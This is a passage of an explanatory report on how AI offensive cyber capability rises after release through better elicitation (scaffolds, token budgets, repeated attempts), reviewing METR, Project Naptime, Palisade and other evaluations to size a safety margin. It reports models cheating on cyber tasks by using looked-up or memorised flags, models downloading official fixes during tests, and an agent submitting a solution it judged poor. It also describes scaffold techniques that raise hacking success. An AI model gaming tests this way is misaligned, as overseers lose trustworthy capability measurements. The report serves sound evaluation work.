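# How much AI offensive cyber skill improves after release through better elicitation, and what safety margin to add

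## What elicitation is and how measured cyber skill can rise after release

Large language models such as GPT and Claude can write and run code, and the strongest can break into simulated company networks without human help. Developers and government institutes therefore test a new model's offensive cyber skill, its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and networks, around the time of its release. The score depends partly on the model and partly on how the testers run it, including the instructions they write, the tools they connect and how long they let an attempt go on. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show the most skill it has, through prompts, tools, better programs around the model, more computing or light further training. Users, researchers and attackers continue this work after release, so an unchanged model can score higher a year later.

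This matters because companies base release decisions on the early score. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. If users later get more from a model than the testers did, a company that keeps the model on its own servers can tighten its protections, but a company that has published the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) cannot recall the copies.

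*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that an outside firm, Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, tested its open model and found it of limited use for attacks. The model did significantly worse than other common open-weight models, and it followed required output formats too poorly for anyone to automate attacks with it. The model's safety team saw no reason to block the release, which is easy to defend given the open models already in circulation. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists failure to follow simple formatting among the faults that a little training or better tooling can fix, so this obstacle to automation may not last.

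### The basic terms

A *model* here means one fixed set of weights, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its first release. By itself it only turns text into more text. To attack a machine it needs a *scaffold*, a program that runs the model's commands and feeds back the results. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built a typical one in *Cybench*. The model writes a command, such as one that prints a file; the scaffold runs it on a Linux system and adds the output to the model's memory; the model writes the next command. They also tried variants with a fuller terminal and with web search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with those than with the standard version and GPT-4o did worse, so a scaffold that helps one model can hinder another. The choice of scaffold can make a large difference. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reported that only Claude Mythos managed to break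 into a live network in the consulting firm's test, until a cheap scaffold closed the gap.

The 40 exercises in Cybench are *capture-the-flag tasks* (CTFs), in which the solver has to find a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. One of them presents a login page with one-time passwords. An attacker can read the flag by entering the username and password found in the files (both are "admin") and exploiting a programming error to skip the one-time password. The solver scores 1 for finding the flag and 0 otherwise.

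A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which an attack needs many linked steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one called The Last Ones, which involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates in *More compute, more capability* that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

Models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of one. The *token budget* is the most text a model may read and write in one attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) set the budget at 50 million tokens for each CTF attempt and count everything towards it, including the model's private reasoning. A scaffold usually resends the model's recent history at every step, so the same passages are counted repeatedly. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt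 with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has a pass@10 of about 0.94. Testers do not know p and have to estimate. The standard method comes from Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*: make n attempts, count the c that succeed, and compute

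pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible picks of k attempts that contain no success. The formula works task by task, and it is a mistake to feed it an average over many tasks. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts help only with the mixed ones.

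A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Testers time human experts on each task (or estimate the time), fit a curve of the model's success rate against that time, and find where the curve crosses the chosen rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on a budget of 2.5 million tokens, meaning that it should succeed in four out of five attempts at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. It also depends on the token budget. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

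Refusals can also lower a score, because benchmarks such as *RangeFactory* (2026) count them as failures, even though a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

### The gap on release day and the gain over time

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the skill a model showed in a test and the skill it could have shown at the time with the best known methods. The *post-release gain* is the rise in a released model's measured skill over a stated period, from any cause other than a new model. Suppose a model scores T in a test at release, could have scored B with the best methods known then, and scores L a year later. The elicitation gap is B − T and the post-release gain is L − T. Either can be stated in tasks solved, in time horizon or in compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. *Forecasting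 future gains due to post training enhancements* uses compute-equivalent gain.

The gap is defined at a single date, and a tester with enough time and money could in principle close it before release. The gain takes time to appear, and some of it may come from things that nobody could have tried on release day. A model can have a gap but show no gain if nobody works on it after release, and it can gain from a newly invented scaffold even if a perfect first test left no gap. In practice nobody tries every known method, so B is always somewhat uncertain and any measured gap is a minimum.

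The post-release gain has three parts, which can go by the names of unused methods, new methods and cheaper computing.

The first testers did not use some elicitation methods that already existed at release. Alongside studies with human experts, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) scored forty CTFs by whether the model solved each in a single response, whereas a scaffold like the one in Cybench lets a model run a series of commands. The cyber tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did use a scaffold, but a general one that nobody had tuned for security work. The report acknowledges this and argues that tuning would not overturn its verdict of "competent but clearly bounded". That may be right, but only a test with a tuned scaffold could settle it.

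New methods are those that people invent after a model's release. No release test can include them, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that they are hard to forecast because a developer can try to imitate a particular attacker but can hardly imitate the entire machine-learning research community. Context compaction is one example. The model replaces the older part of its work log with its own summary, so an attempt can continue past the amount of text the model can hold at once. Any model released before people invented this method would gain from it, with no change to its weights.

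Cheaper computing covers only token budgets that were too expensive at release and became affordable later. AISI notes that such budgets come within reach as the price per token falls. But if a tester stops at 2 million tokens when 50 million would have cost $10, the resulting shortfall counts as an unused method, because the larger budget was already affordable. Separating the two therefore requires a spending limit per attempt, and the right limit depends on which attacker is the concern. An intelligence service could have paid on release day for attempts that a lone criminal can afford only two years later.

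None of this includes progress from one model to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the institute's hardest range, while the two Astra models solved it in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median cost of a solve fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both results are differences between models, so the drop in cost can't be attributed to cheaper computing alone.

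Updates under an unchanged name are harder to spot. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved states of the weights) of Claude Mythos Preview. It reported that the later one solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Anyone who looked only at the name could mistake that gain for better elicitation. METR (2024) separated model updates from elicitation in an early experiment with GPT-4. It first ran successive OpenAI versions in one simple scaffold, then held the last version fixed and improved the scaffold. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model. Light further training by outsiders also changes the weights, but it counts as elicitation here, partly by convention and partly because anyone with a copy of the weights can do it at little cost to bring out what the model already has.

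### An invented example: from 30 tasks to 55

Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 CTFs in its release test, with a simple scaffold and 2 million tokens per attempt. A year later, an outside team reports that the same model solves 55 of them. Where did the extra 25 come from?

Some of the later solves may not reflect real skill, because people post solutions online over the year and a model with web access can look them up. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs of 22 models on 23 cyber tasks and found that, under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating of this or a similar kind. Without those passes, the average success rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1%. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes how to use the record of each run to check whether the model carried out an exploit or took a shortcut, such as using a memorised flag. A sensible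 way to rule out chance, used by McFadyen and colleagues, is to count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five attempts succeed. The testers should also rerun the original set-up on the original weights. If that again solves about 30 tasks, and all 55 later solves hold up, there are 25 tasks to explain.

Suppose the spending limit is $10 per attempt, which bought 10 million tokens at release and buys 50 million a year later. We can then break down the gain using four more measurements, all on the release weights.

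| Methods | Tokens per attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Release test as run | 2 million | 30 |
| Best published by release day | 10 million | 42 |
| Best published by release day | 50 million | 45 |
| Best published a year later | 10 million | 49 |
| Best published a year later | 50 million | 55 |

The rise from 30 to 42 is the elicitation gap, the 12 tasks that the first testers missed even though the methods and money needed to solve them were available. The other 13 became solvable only later. New methods add 7 tasks if the budget stays at 10 million tokens (42 to 49), and cheaper computing adds 3 if the methods stay as they were on release day (42 to 45). The model solves the remaining 3 only with both, so crediting them to either cause would be arbitrary. This could happen if, say, long attempts became useful only with a new way of summarising the work log. The breakdown is correct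 only if a better set-up solves every task that a weaker one solved, and GPT-4o's trouble with the richer Cybench scaffolds is a reason to check this task by task.

More thorough testing before release would have found the 12, but the developer could only have forecast the 13 and added a safety margin to allow for them.

Some of these measurements require almost no extra testing. Testers can run each set of methods once at 50 million tokens, then count which attempts had succeeded by 10 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues that claims about budgets are most credible when they rest on paired comparisons like this, which apply the lower limit afterwards to the same completed run. METR could do this in its GPT-4 experiment because its agents did not know their budgets. An agent that knows it has only 10 million tokens may work faster, and so do better within that limit than the truncated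 run suggests.

Reconstructing the best methods available on release day is harder. A year later, the testers know which methods worked on these 100 tasks, and they will be tempted to pick an old scaffold that suits those tasks. That would overstate the elicitation gap and understate the gain from new methods. In its time-horizon work, METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small development set of tasks before running the separate, larger test set. Doing the same here would offer some protection.

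## The case that little is left to gain from a well-trained model

A model that has only learned to predict text tends to make a poor agent, even if it knows a lot about security. It gets the format of commands wrong, loses track of its plan or stops early, and a good scaffold can make up for some of this. Developers now remove the same faults in training by having the model attempt huge numbers of tasks that a program can check and reinforcing whatever led to success. This is a kind of elicitation, on a scale that few outsiders could pay for, so anyone who tries a better prompt or scaffold after release should find little left to fix.

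The argument is most convincing for programming and security exercises, because a program can check the answers. The argument assumes that the outsider does not change the model's weights and uses about as much compute as the first testers did. It therefore does not cover gains from larger token budgets, which multiplied one model's cyber time horizon by six in AISI's tests.

If this view is right, two competent scaffolds should get nearly the same score from the same model. METR has checked this several times since 2024.

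### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR published its GPT-4 experiment, which kept model updates and scaffold changes apart, in March 2024. Its evaluation protocol recommended a safety margin for later improvements, and it wanted a rough idea of how large those improvements might be. The team used four scaffolds, which roughly retrace its own progress over the previous year:

- *basic* picked out commands from the model's plain text and could run only Bash (the usual Linux command line) and Python.
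- *chat* used OpenAI's own message format and its syntax for calling tools.
- *all tools* added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and looking at images, along with better prompts and various repairs.
- *all tools + RM* had the model propose eight possible actions at every step. A reward model scored the eight, and the scaffold carried out the best one. The reward model was a copy of the same language model, which METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

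Three versions of GPT-4 ran in the basic scaffold: the base model, OpenAI's first release version and the June 2023 update. The base model's prompt included a worked example to show how an agent behaves. Only the June update ran in the other three scaffolds.

The 195 tasks came from 12 families, and METR picked them to be moderately easy for the agents of the time. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the weight, and programming and computer administration another 36%. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. The agents' success rates had levelled off by that limit.

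In the basic scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points) and the June version on 30% (±6 points). OpenAI's training therefore added 26 points, calculated from the unrounded rates, which is about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 added in METR's best scaffold. METR's improvements then raised the rate from 30% to 38%, but the rise was not statistically significant. Two public agents available at the time, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

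The 8-point rise comes close to a direct measurement of a post-release gain, because the model stayed fixed while one team improved its scaffolds with about a year's work. The rise is much smaller than the gain from OpenAI's training. But if the errors in the two success rates are independent, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points. A 16-point gain would mean solving about 50% more tasks than before.

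METR gave reasons why its numbers could be too high or too low. They might be too high because the team chose tasks that would distinguish between agents of roughly this strength, and kept some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. The team also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. More work on those prompts would have reduced the 26 points, but not the 8 points.

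However, METR called its results inconclusive and expected "substantial headroom" to remain. It could fine-tune only through OpenAI's paid service, which allowed one basic kind of training, and it thought full access to the weights might give much stronger results. It had also not tried some obvious methods, such as training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. It suspected that dangerous skills might be further from the work OpenAI had trained the model for, which would leave more easy improvements for others to find. These reservations matter most for open-weight models.

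A more basic problem is that the experiment could have missed any gain in hacking skill, however large. The security tasks were two exercises from the training site HackTheBox, both with the site's easiest rating, and together they carried 2% of the weight. If METR's work had taken the agent from failing both to solving both every time, the overall score would have risen by 2 points, well within the error.

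### Claude Code and Codex against plainer scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more engineering work into their commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, than an evaluator could. Some people therefore doubted METR's time horizons, which it measured with its own simpler scaffolds. In February 2026, a METR researcher tested whether the commercial agents did better.

One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is a bare loop like the one in Cybench. The other, Triframe, resembles the reward-model scaffold of 2024. Before every step, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and further copies compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the winning proposal. METR already had a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and for GPT-5 in Triframe, and preliminary results suggested that each model did better in that scaffold than in the other. The researcher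 added Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

METR compares two horizons with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything Codex was worse. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The researcher looked for faults in the set-up that could have hidden an advantage. In some runs the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored them. The token budgets, 8 million per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, may also have been too small, since the results for Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the limit. But a second measurement with 32 million tokens barely changed the horizon.

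The tests had some limits. A version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained for coding might suit Codex better, although the researcher doubted it would more than double the horizon. The software connecting the two products to METR's tests was also rough, and small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might have helped moderately. Claude Code and Codex mostly serve people who check in as the work proceeds, and this affected how the agents behaved. GPT-5 in Codex would finish by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

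This is good evidence that METR wasn't missing a large gain from an off-the-shelf scaffold. It is weaker evidence about small gains. A bootstrap percentage shows how reliably one scaffold beats another, but not by how much, and time horizon estimates are uncertain enough that an improvement of a third could easily go unnoticed. An improvement of that size would still matter to a company whose model is just under a capability threshold.

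METR had also run informal trials in 2025, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 in Claude Code and with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, and saw no major improvement. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of under an hour in Codex, against 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold. A simple scaffold with context compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's own, though it had received much less tuning. The task sets were not identical, so the comparison is rough. Still, a tester who relied on the vendor's scaffold would have missed well over half of the measured horizon. Scaffolds clearly could matter for this model, but METR already had a good one.

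METR also accepted, without verification, OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

Scaffold effects have since become harder to see in METR's numbers. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a guide to setting up Codex from OpenAI and reported results from ReAct. The 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement. With estimates this far apart, a scaffold that doubled the model's real skill would be hard to detect. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were getting harder to measure.

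### Comparisons with newer models

Other researchers have run larger comparisons, mostly on programming. The most careful is Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), where "harness" means scaffold. They noticed that earlier studies usually ran each model once in each scaffold, although ten runs of the same set-up can differ by up to 6 percentage points. So they compared how much scores change when the scaffold changes with how much they vary between runs of the same set-up.

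One study tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on repairing real code from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. It ran them in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning one scaffold. On a larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is one of the clearest null results on the subject. One weakness is that Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of the tasks it completed in the larger set, so a better scaffold had little room to help. The weaker models had more room to improve, since several solved only about half of the hard tasks.

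The exceptions were particular pairings of model and scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode didn't continue answers that had hit the length limit. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A tester who uses only one scaffold can't tell whether a model is one of these exceptions.

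An average can also hide opposite effects. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private programming tasks, each in its developer's scaffold and in a neutral one. The overall differences were about 1 point in either direction. But Opus 4.8 was 9 points worse at repairing code repositories in Anthropic's scaffold than in the neutral one, and almost 24 points better at contest problems. There were only 19 contest problems, and Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the data, so the pattern needs a fresh test. If it holds up, finding no effect on one kind of task is weak evidence that there is none on another.

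*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) compared three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and most of these gaps were indistinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. An attacker with plenty of money might not care, but one on a tight budget would run out of tokens before finishing if they used the wasteful scaffold.

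Away from programming, some gaps are much larger. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of work. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions varied by 28 points across three scaffolds. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, as the argument from training implies, but found no such pattern. The 28-point gap should be discounted somewhat. It excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two. Most importantly, Starace switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning to save money, so scaffolds that make a model write a plan first may have helped only by restoring some of that reasoning.

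The result hardest to reconcile with this view comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model, at the "high" reasoning setting, scored 54.8% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in a second scaffold, for less than half the cost. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model saves. The second preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already described a threefold improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two changes.

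These models were extremely well trained, yet changing the scaffold transformed their scores. A defender of the view can reply that the standard scaffold discarded reasoning that the models normally build on, and that the fix was two settings in OpenAI's own service, so outsiders had nothing to discover. That seems right, but it narrows the claim to say that little is left to gain once a well-trained model runs in a scaffold that suits its training. A tester may not know whether the scaffold is suitable. Even OpenAI was puzzled at first by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores.

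Nearly all of the 2026 evidence also compares scaffolds that existed at the same time, so it is evidence about the elicitation gap and only indirectly about what people will invent over the following year. METR's 8 points from 2024, though uncertain, are still the closest thing here to a measurement over time.

### From general scaffolds to specialised cyber tools

METR's later tests do include some security work, because HCAST, one of the three task sets behind its time horizons, covers cybersecurity along with machine learning and software engineering. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, says that CTFs and machine-learning tasks made up most of the 14 tasks in one influential range of lengths, and that OpenAI has openly targeted both skills in its Codex models. If developers train heavily on CTFs, the view predicts that new scaffolds will add little to CTF performance,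 and METR's null result fits.

However, this is only weak evidence about hacking, because METR calculated one horizon per scaffold from all the tasks together. An improvement in hacking could have been cancelled out by a loss elsewhere, as happened with the two kinds of programming task in Arjmandi's study. There are also so few tasks in the relevant range that one or two lucky solves can noticeably shift the result.

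Finding no gain from switching between ReAct, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent is also weak evidence about whether a specialised cyber scaffold would help. All three let the model run commands on a computer, and they differ mainly in their prompts, their file tools and how they handle a long history. For code repair, a strong model needs little more than a command line. A specialised cyber scaffold might add a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into something like readable source code, or a running list of every machine and password the agent has found.

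How much such additions help probably depends on what the model can do for itself. With internet access and a command line, a capable model can install a free decompiler and keep its own list, so the specialised scaffold mostly saves time and tokens. Evaluators often cut off internet access, for good reasons. When Liu and Han allowed it in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of their attempts. But a model in a sealed test, unlike one used by an attacker, has only the tools the testers installed, and however well trained it is, it would have to build any missing tool itself.

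The argument from training is also weaker for long intrusions than for CTFs. A developer can generate CTFs by the thousand and score them automatically. A realistic company network is much more expensive to build and takes many more steps to attack, so it is harder to train models on such networks at the same scale. In the Booz Allen test, a cheap scaffold let other models match Claude Mythos at breaking into a live network. This suggests that training had left room for a scaffold to improve those models, though one consulting firm's test can't show how common such cases are.

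The null result applies best to a CTF where the usual tools are already installed and the scaffold preserves the model's reasoning. Under those conditions, a tester has little reason to expect a large improvement from switching to another general scaffold at the same token budget. The software comparisons are much weaker evidence about attacks on whole networks, for which evaluators need direct tests with specialised tools, equal budgets and repeated runs.

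## The case that first tests miss much of the skill

METR found small gains when it compared scaffolds that already worked fairly well, but many first tests use much cruder ones. The people who build a benchmark mainly want to publish a set of tasks, and they may put little effort into the agent they run on it. On this view, a second team that gives the same model better tools and room to think will often find far more skill than the first did.

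The best-known evidence, from 2024 and early 2025, concerns models that newer ones have long overtaken, but it can still show how much skill a weak first test can miss. However, the headline figures usually compare two tests that differ in several ways at once, such as the model, the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring, so only part of each rise comes from elicitation.

### Project Naptime and Meta's benchmark

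In April 2024, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests from Meta meant partly for developers who want to check a model before release. Some of the tests ask a model to exploit flaws in small, randomly generated programs of about 100 lines. In the buffer overflow test, the program copies its input into a space that is too small, and the model has to find an input that overflows it and makes the program print a score it could not normally reach. In the advanced memory corruption test, the model has to make the program crash. Partial solutions earn partial credit, and a full solution scores 1. Most models failed to solve the exploitation tests completely, and Meta's team concluded that the models needed further work to become proficient.

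Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, reported raising the top score from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the advanced memory corruption tests. They thought Meta's setup was unrealistically hard. In Meta's test, the model received the source code and had to reply with only the attacking input, in a fixed format. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that was almost right.

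Their own system, Project Naptime, follows five principles drawn from how human researchers work. The model gets space to reason. It works interactively, so it can test and revise its ideas. It has specialised tools: a browser for navigating the code, a Python interpreter for exact calculations, and a debugger that pauses a running program and shows its memory. A program checks every proposed solution. Finally, the model makes several independent attempts, because Glazunov and Brand found that it explored different ideas very inefficiently within a single attempt.

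Only two models appear in both teams' results, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The 0.24 belongs to neither of them. Meta had measured GPT-4 Turbo at 0.16 on memory corruption, so the second headline compares two different models. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's prompt themselves, which allows a fairer comparison. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, corrected |
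|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 answer | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 answers | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The memory corruption scores in the table partly reflect a change in scoring. Glazunov and Brand added a tool that detects illegal memory access more reliably, and this alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt from 0.16 to 0.32, although the model's answers were no better than before. The last column corrects for an unintended check in many of the generated programs. Almost any odd input would trip this check, which gave the model an easy way to cause a crash. With that correction, the score after 20 attempts was 0.55.

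The case for elicitation is very strong on buffer overflow. One Naptime attempt allows up to 16 steps, so it uses roughly as many model calls as 20 single answers, although the later calls are longer because they include the earlier steps. The Naptime attempt scored 0.71, compared with 0.20 for the 20 answers. All successes with Meta's prompt were partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected that approach to level off at around 0.50 however often they repeated it.

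The results for memory corruption are different. On the corrected test, one attempt with all of Naptime's tools scored 0.32, the same as 20 answers without tools. The tools helped only over repeated attempts, because the answers without tools had stopped improving by about 20 tries and Naptime had not. With equal numbers of attempts and the shortcut removed, the score rises from 0.32 to 0.55, less than half the headline rise.

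GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing on buffer overflow (0.19 to 0.21 after 20 attempts). Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs some minimum skill to use such a system at all, because it has to make many tool calls in a row without a mistake. But the prompt also hurt the weaker models, because it didn't include the fact that the task was to exploit a vulnerability. Adding one sentence with this information raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

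Most of this rise was an elicitation gap that Meta could have found, because it came from methods that already existed. Debuggers, Python and step-by-step reasoning were all available when Meta ran its test, and Project Zero had been building Naptime since the middle of 2023. It is less clear how much the gap mattered for real attacks. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that such tools needed substantial progress before they could affect a security researcher's daily work, because the test always contains a flaw and the model knows how to reach it.

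### Palisade and the high-school exercises

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported solving 95% of them with AI agents in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, December 2024). Earlier studies had reported 29%, 40% and 72%, and Palisade concluded that those studies had not drawn out the models' full skill.

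The 29% comes from Google DeepMind, which ran its own Gemini 1.0 and solved 24 of 81 tasks. Palisade used OpenAI models, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the agent. The 40% is the benchmark's original result, for GPT-4 on all 100 tasks. Palisade left out 15 tasks, of which twelve needed internet pages that were no longer available, two needed the model to see images, and one had an answer that no longer matched its website. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it changes the percentages. When Palisade ran GPT-4 in the original agent, it again solved 40 tasks, which is 47% of the remaining 85. Ten attempts per task brought it to 62%. So leaving out those tasks and allowing ten attempts would have raised GPT-4's score from 40% to 62% without any improvement to the agent.

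The 72% is the score of EnIGMA, an agent with special interactive tools, on all 100 tasks. Palisade dropped 15 of those tasks. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, it solved 85% of the rest, and Palisade's lead shrinks from 23 points to about 10. Palisade's best result also combined two models, with GPT-4o doing the work and the newer o1-preview writing a plan partway through.

Palisade also ran GPT-4o in both the old agent and the new one, on the same 85 tasks. In the old agent, it solved 26 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. In the new agent, where GPT-4o also wrote the plan, it solved 79 in five attempts. Going from one attempt to ten therefore added 17 tasks, and the new agent added at least 36 more with half as many attempts.

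The old agent allowed ten commands per attempt, kept only the last five in its history, and cut the output of each to 500 characters. Palisade's agent kept the full history, with up to 3,500 characters per output, and eventually allowed 30 turns. It ran on a version of Linux made for security work, with tools installed that the model had tried to use. It used an OpenAI feature that forces the model's output into a fixed format, so fewer commands failed because of formatting. It also followed the ReAct pattern, in which the model writes a thought before each command.

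To find out which parts mattered, Palisade changed the final agent in one respect at a time. Each version had five attempts per task.

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No added software | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
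| Old method of reading commands, without the fixed format | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini does the work instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

The 10-turn row helps rule out the explanation that the new agent did better only because it worked longer. Five attempts of 10 turns allow at most 50 commands, half the old agent's total over ten attempts, but the new agent solved 77 tasks and the old one solved 43. The new agent may also have used only GPT-4o in these runs, because o1-preview's plan normally came just before turn 12. With that plan, even GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, solved 71 tasks in the new agent, far more than GPT-4o solved in the old one.

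Removing any one improvement reduces the number of tasks solved by at most 8, though the new agent solves at least 34 more than the old one. Either the improvements can partly substitute for one another, or most of the gain came from features that every row shares, such as the written thoughts and the longer memory. Turtayev and colleagues consider ReAct their most important improvement, which is plausible, but the table has no row without it.

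The same table partly supports the opposing view. Once the agent had the basic loop, planning, extra tools and longer runs added only 3 or 4 tasks each. METR found little difference between competent scaffolds. Both results are consistent with the big gain coming from replacing a bad scaffold with a decent one. However, only four tasks remained unsolved, which left little room for improvement, and these exercises can't show how much a better agent would add on harder ones.

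The figure of 79 may be too high, because Palisade improved its agent over several weeks by reading the records of its runs on the same tasks it then reported. It installed the tools those tasks called for and tried a more elaborate search method specifically on the ones still unsolved. An agent tuned this way should do somewhat worse on new exercises of equal difficulty. The starting point of 26 may also be too low, since the older GPT-4 solved 40 in the same agent. That agent seems to have suited GPT-4o especially badly, so part of the later gain only made up for the poor fit.

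The models may also have seen the answers in training. Palisade became suspicious when an agent stuck on one task submitted the flag for another. The team then told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks. It got nine right, seven of them within a turn or two, which Palisade took as a sign that those tasks were easy. Palisade suspected that the training data contained part of the benchmark but could not confirm it.

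Contamination is a more serious problem for the 95% than for the rise from 43 to 79. Both agents used GPT-4o, so memorised flags would have lifted both scores. The new agent could have been better at getting the model to recall them, but subtracting all nine tasks from its score alone would still leave 70. Checking for memorised flags requires reading the runs. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* traces how six 2026 models obtained their flags on four benchmarks, which still include InterCode-CTF.

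Most of the 36 tasks again count toward the elicitation gap. Researchers had described ReAct in 2022, before GPT-4o existed, and a longer memory and preinstalled software required no invention. Palisade later reported that the whole effort took five weeks.

### Cybench under a second agent

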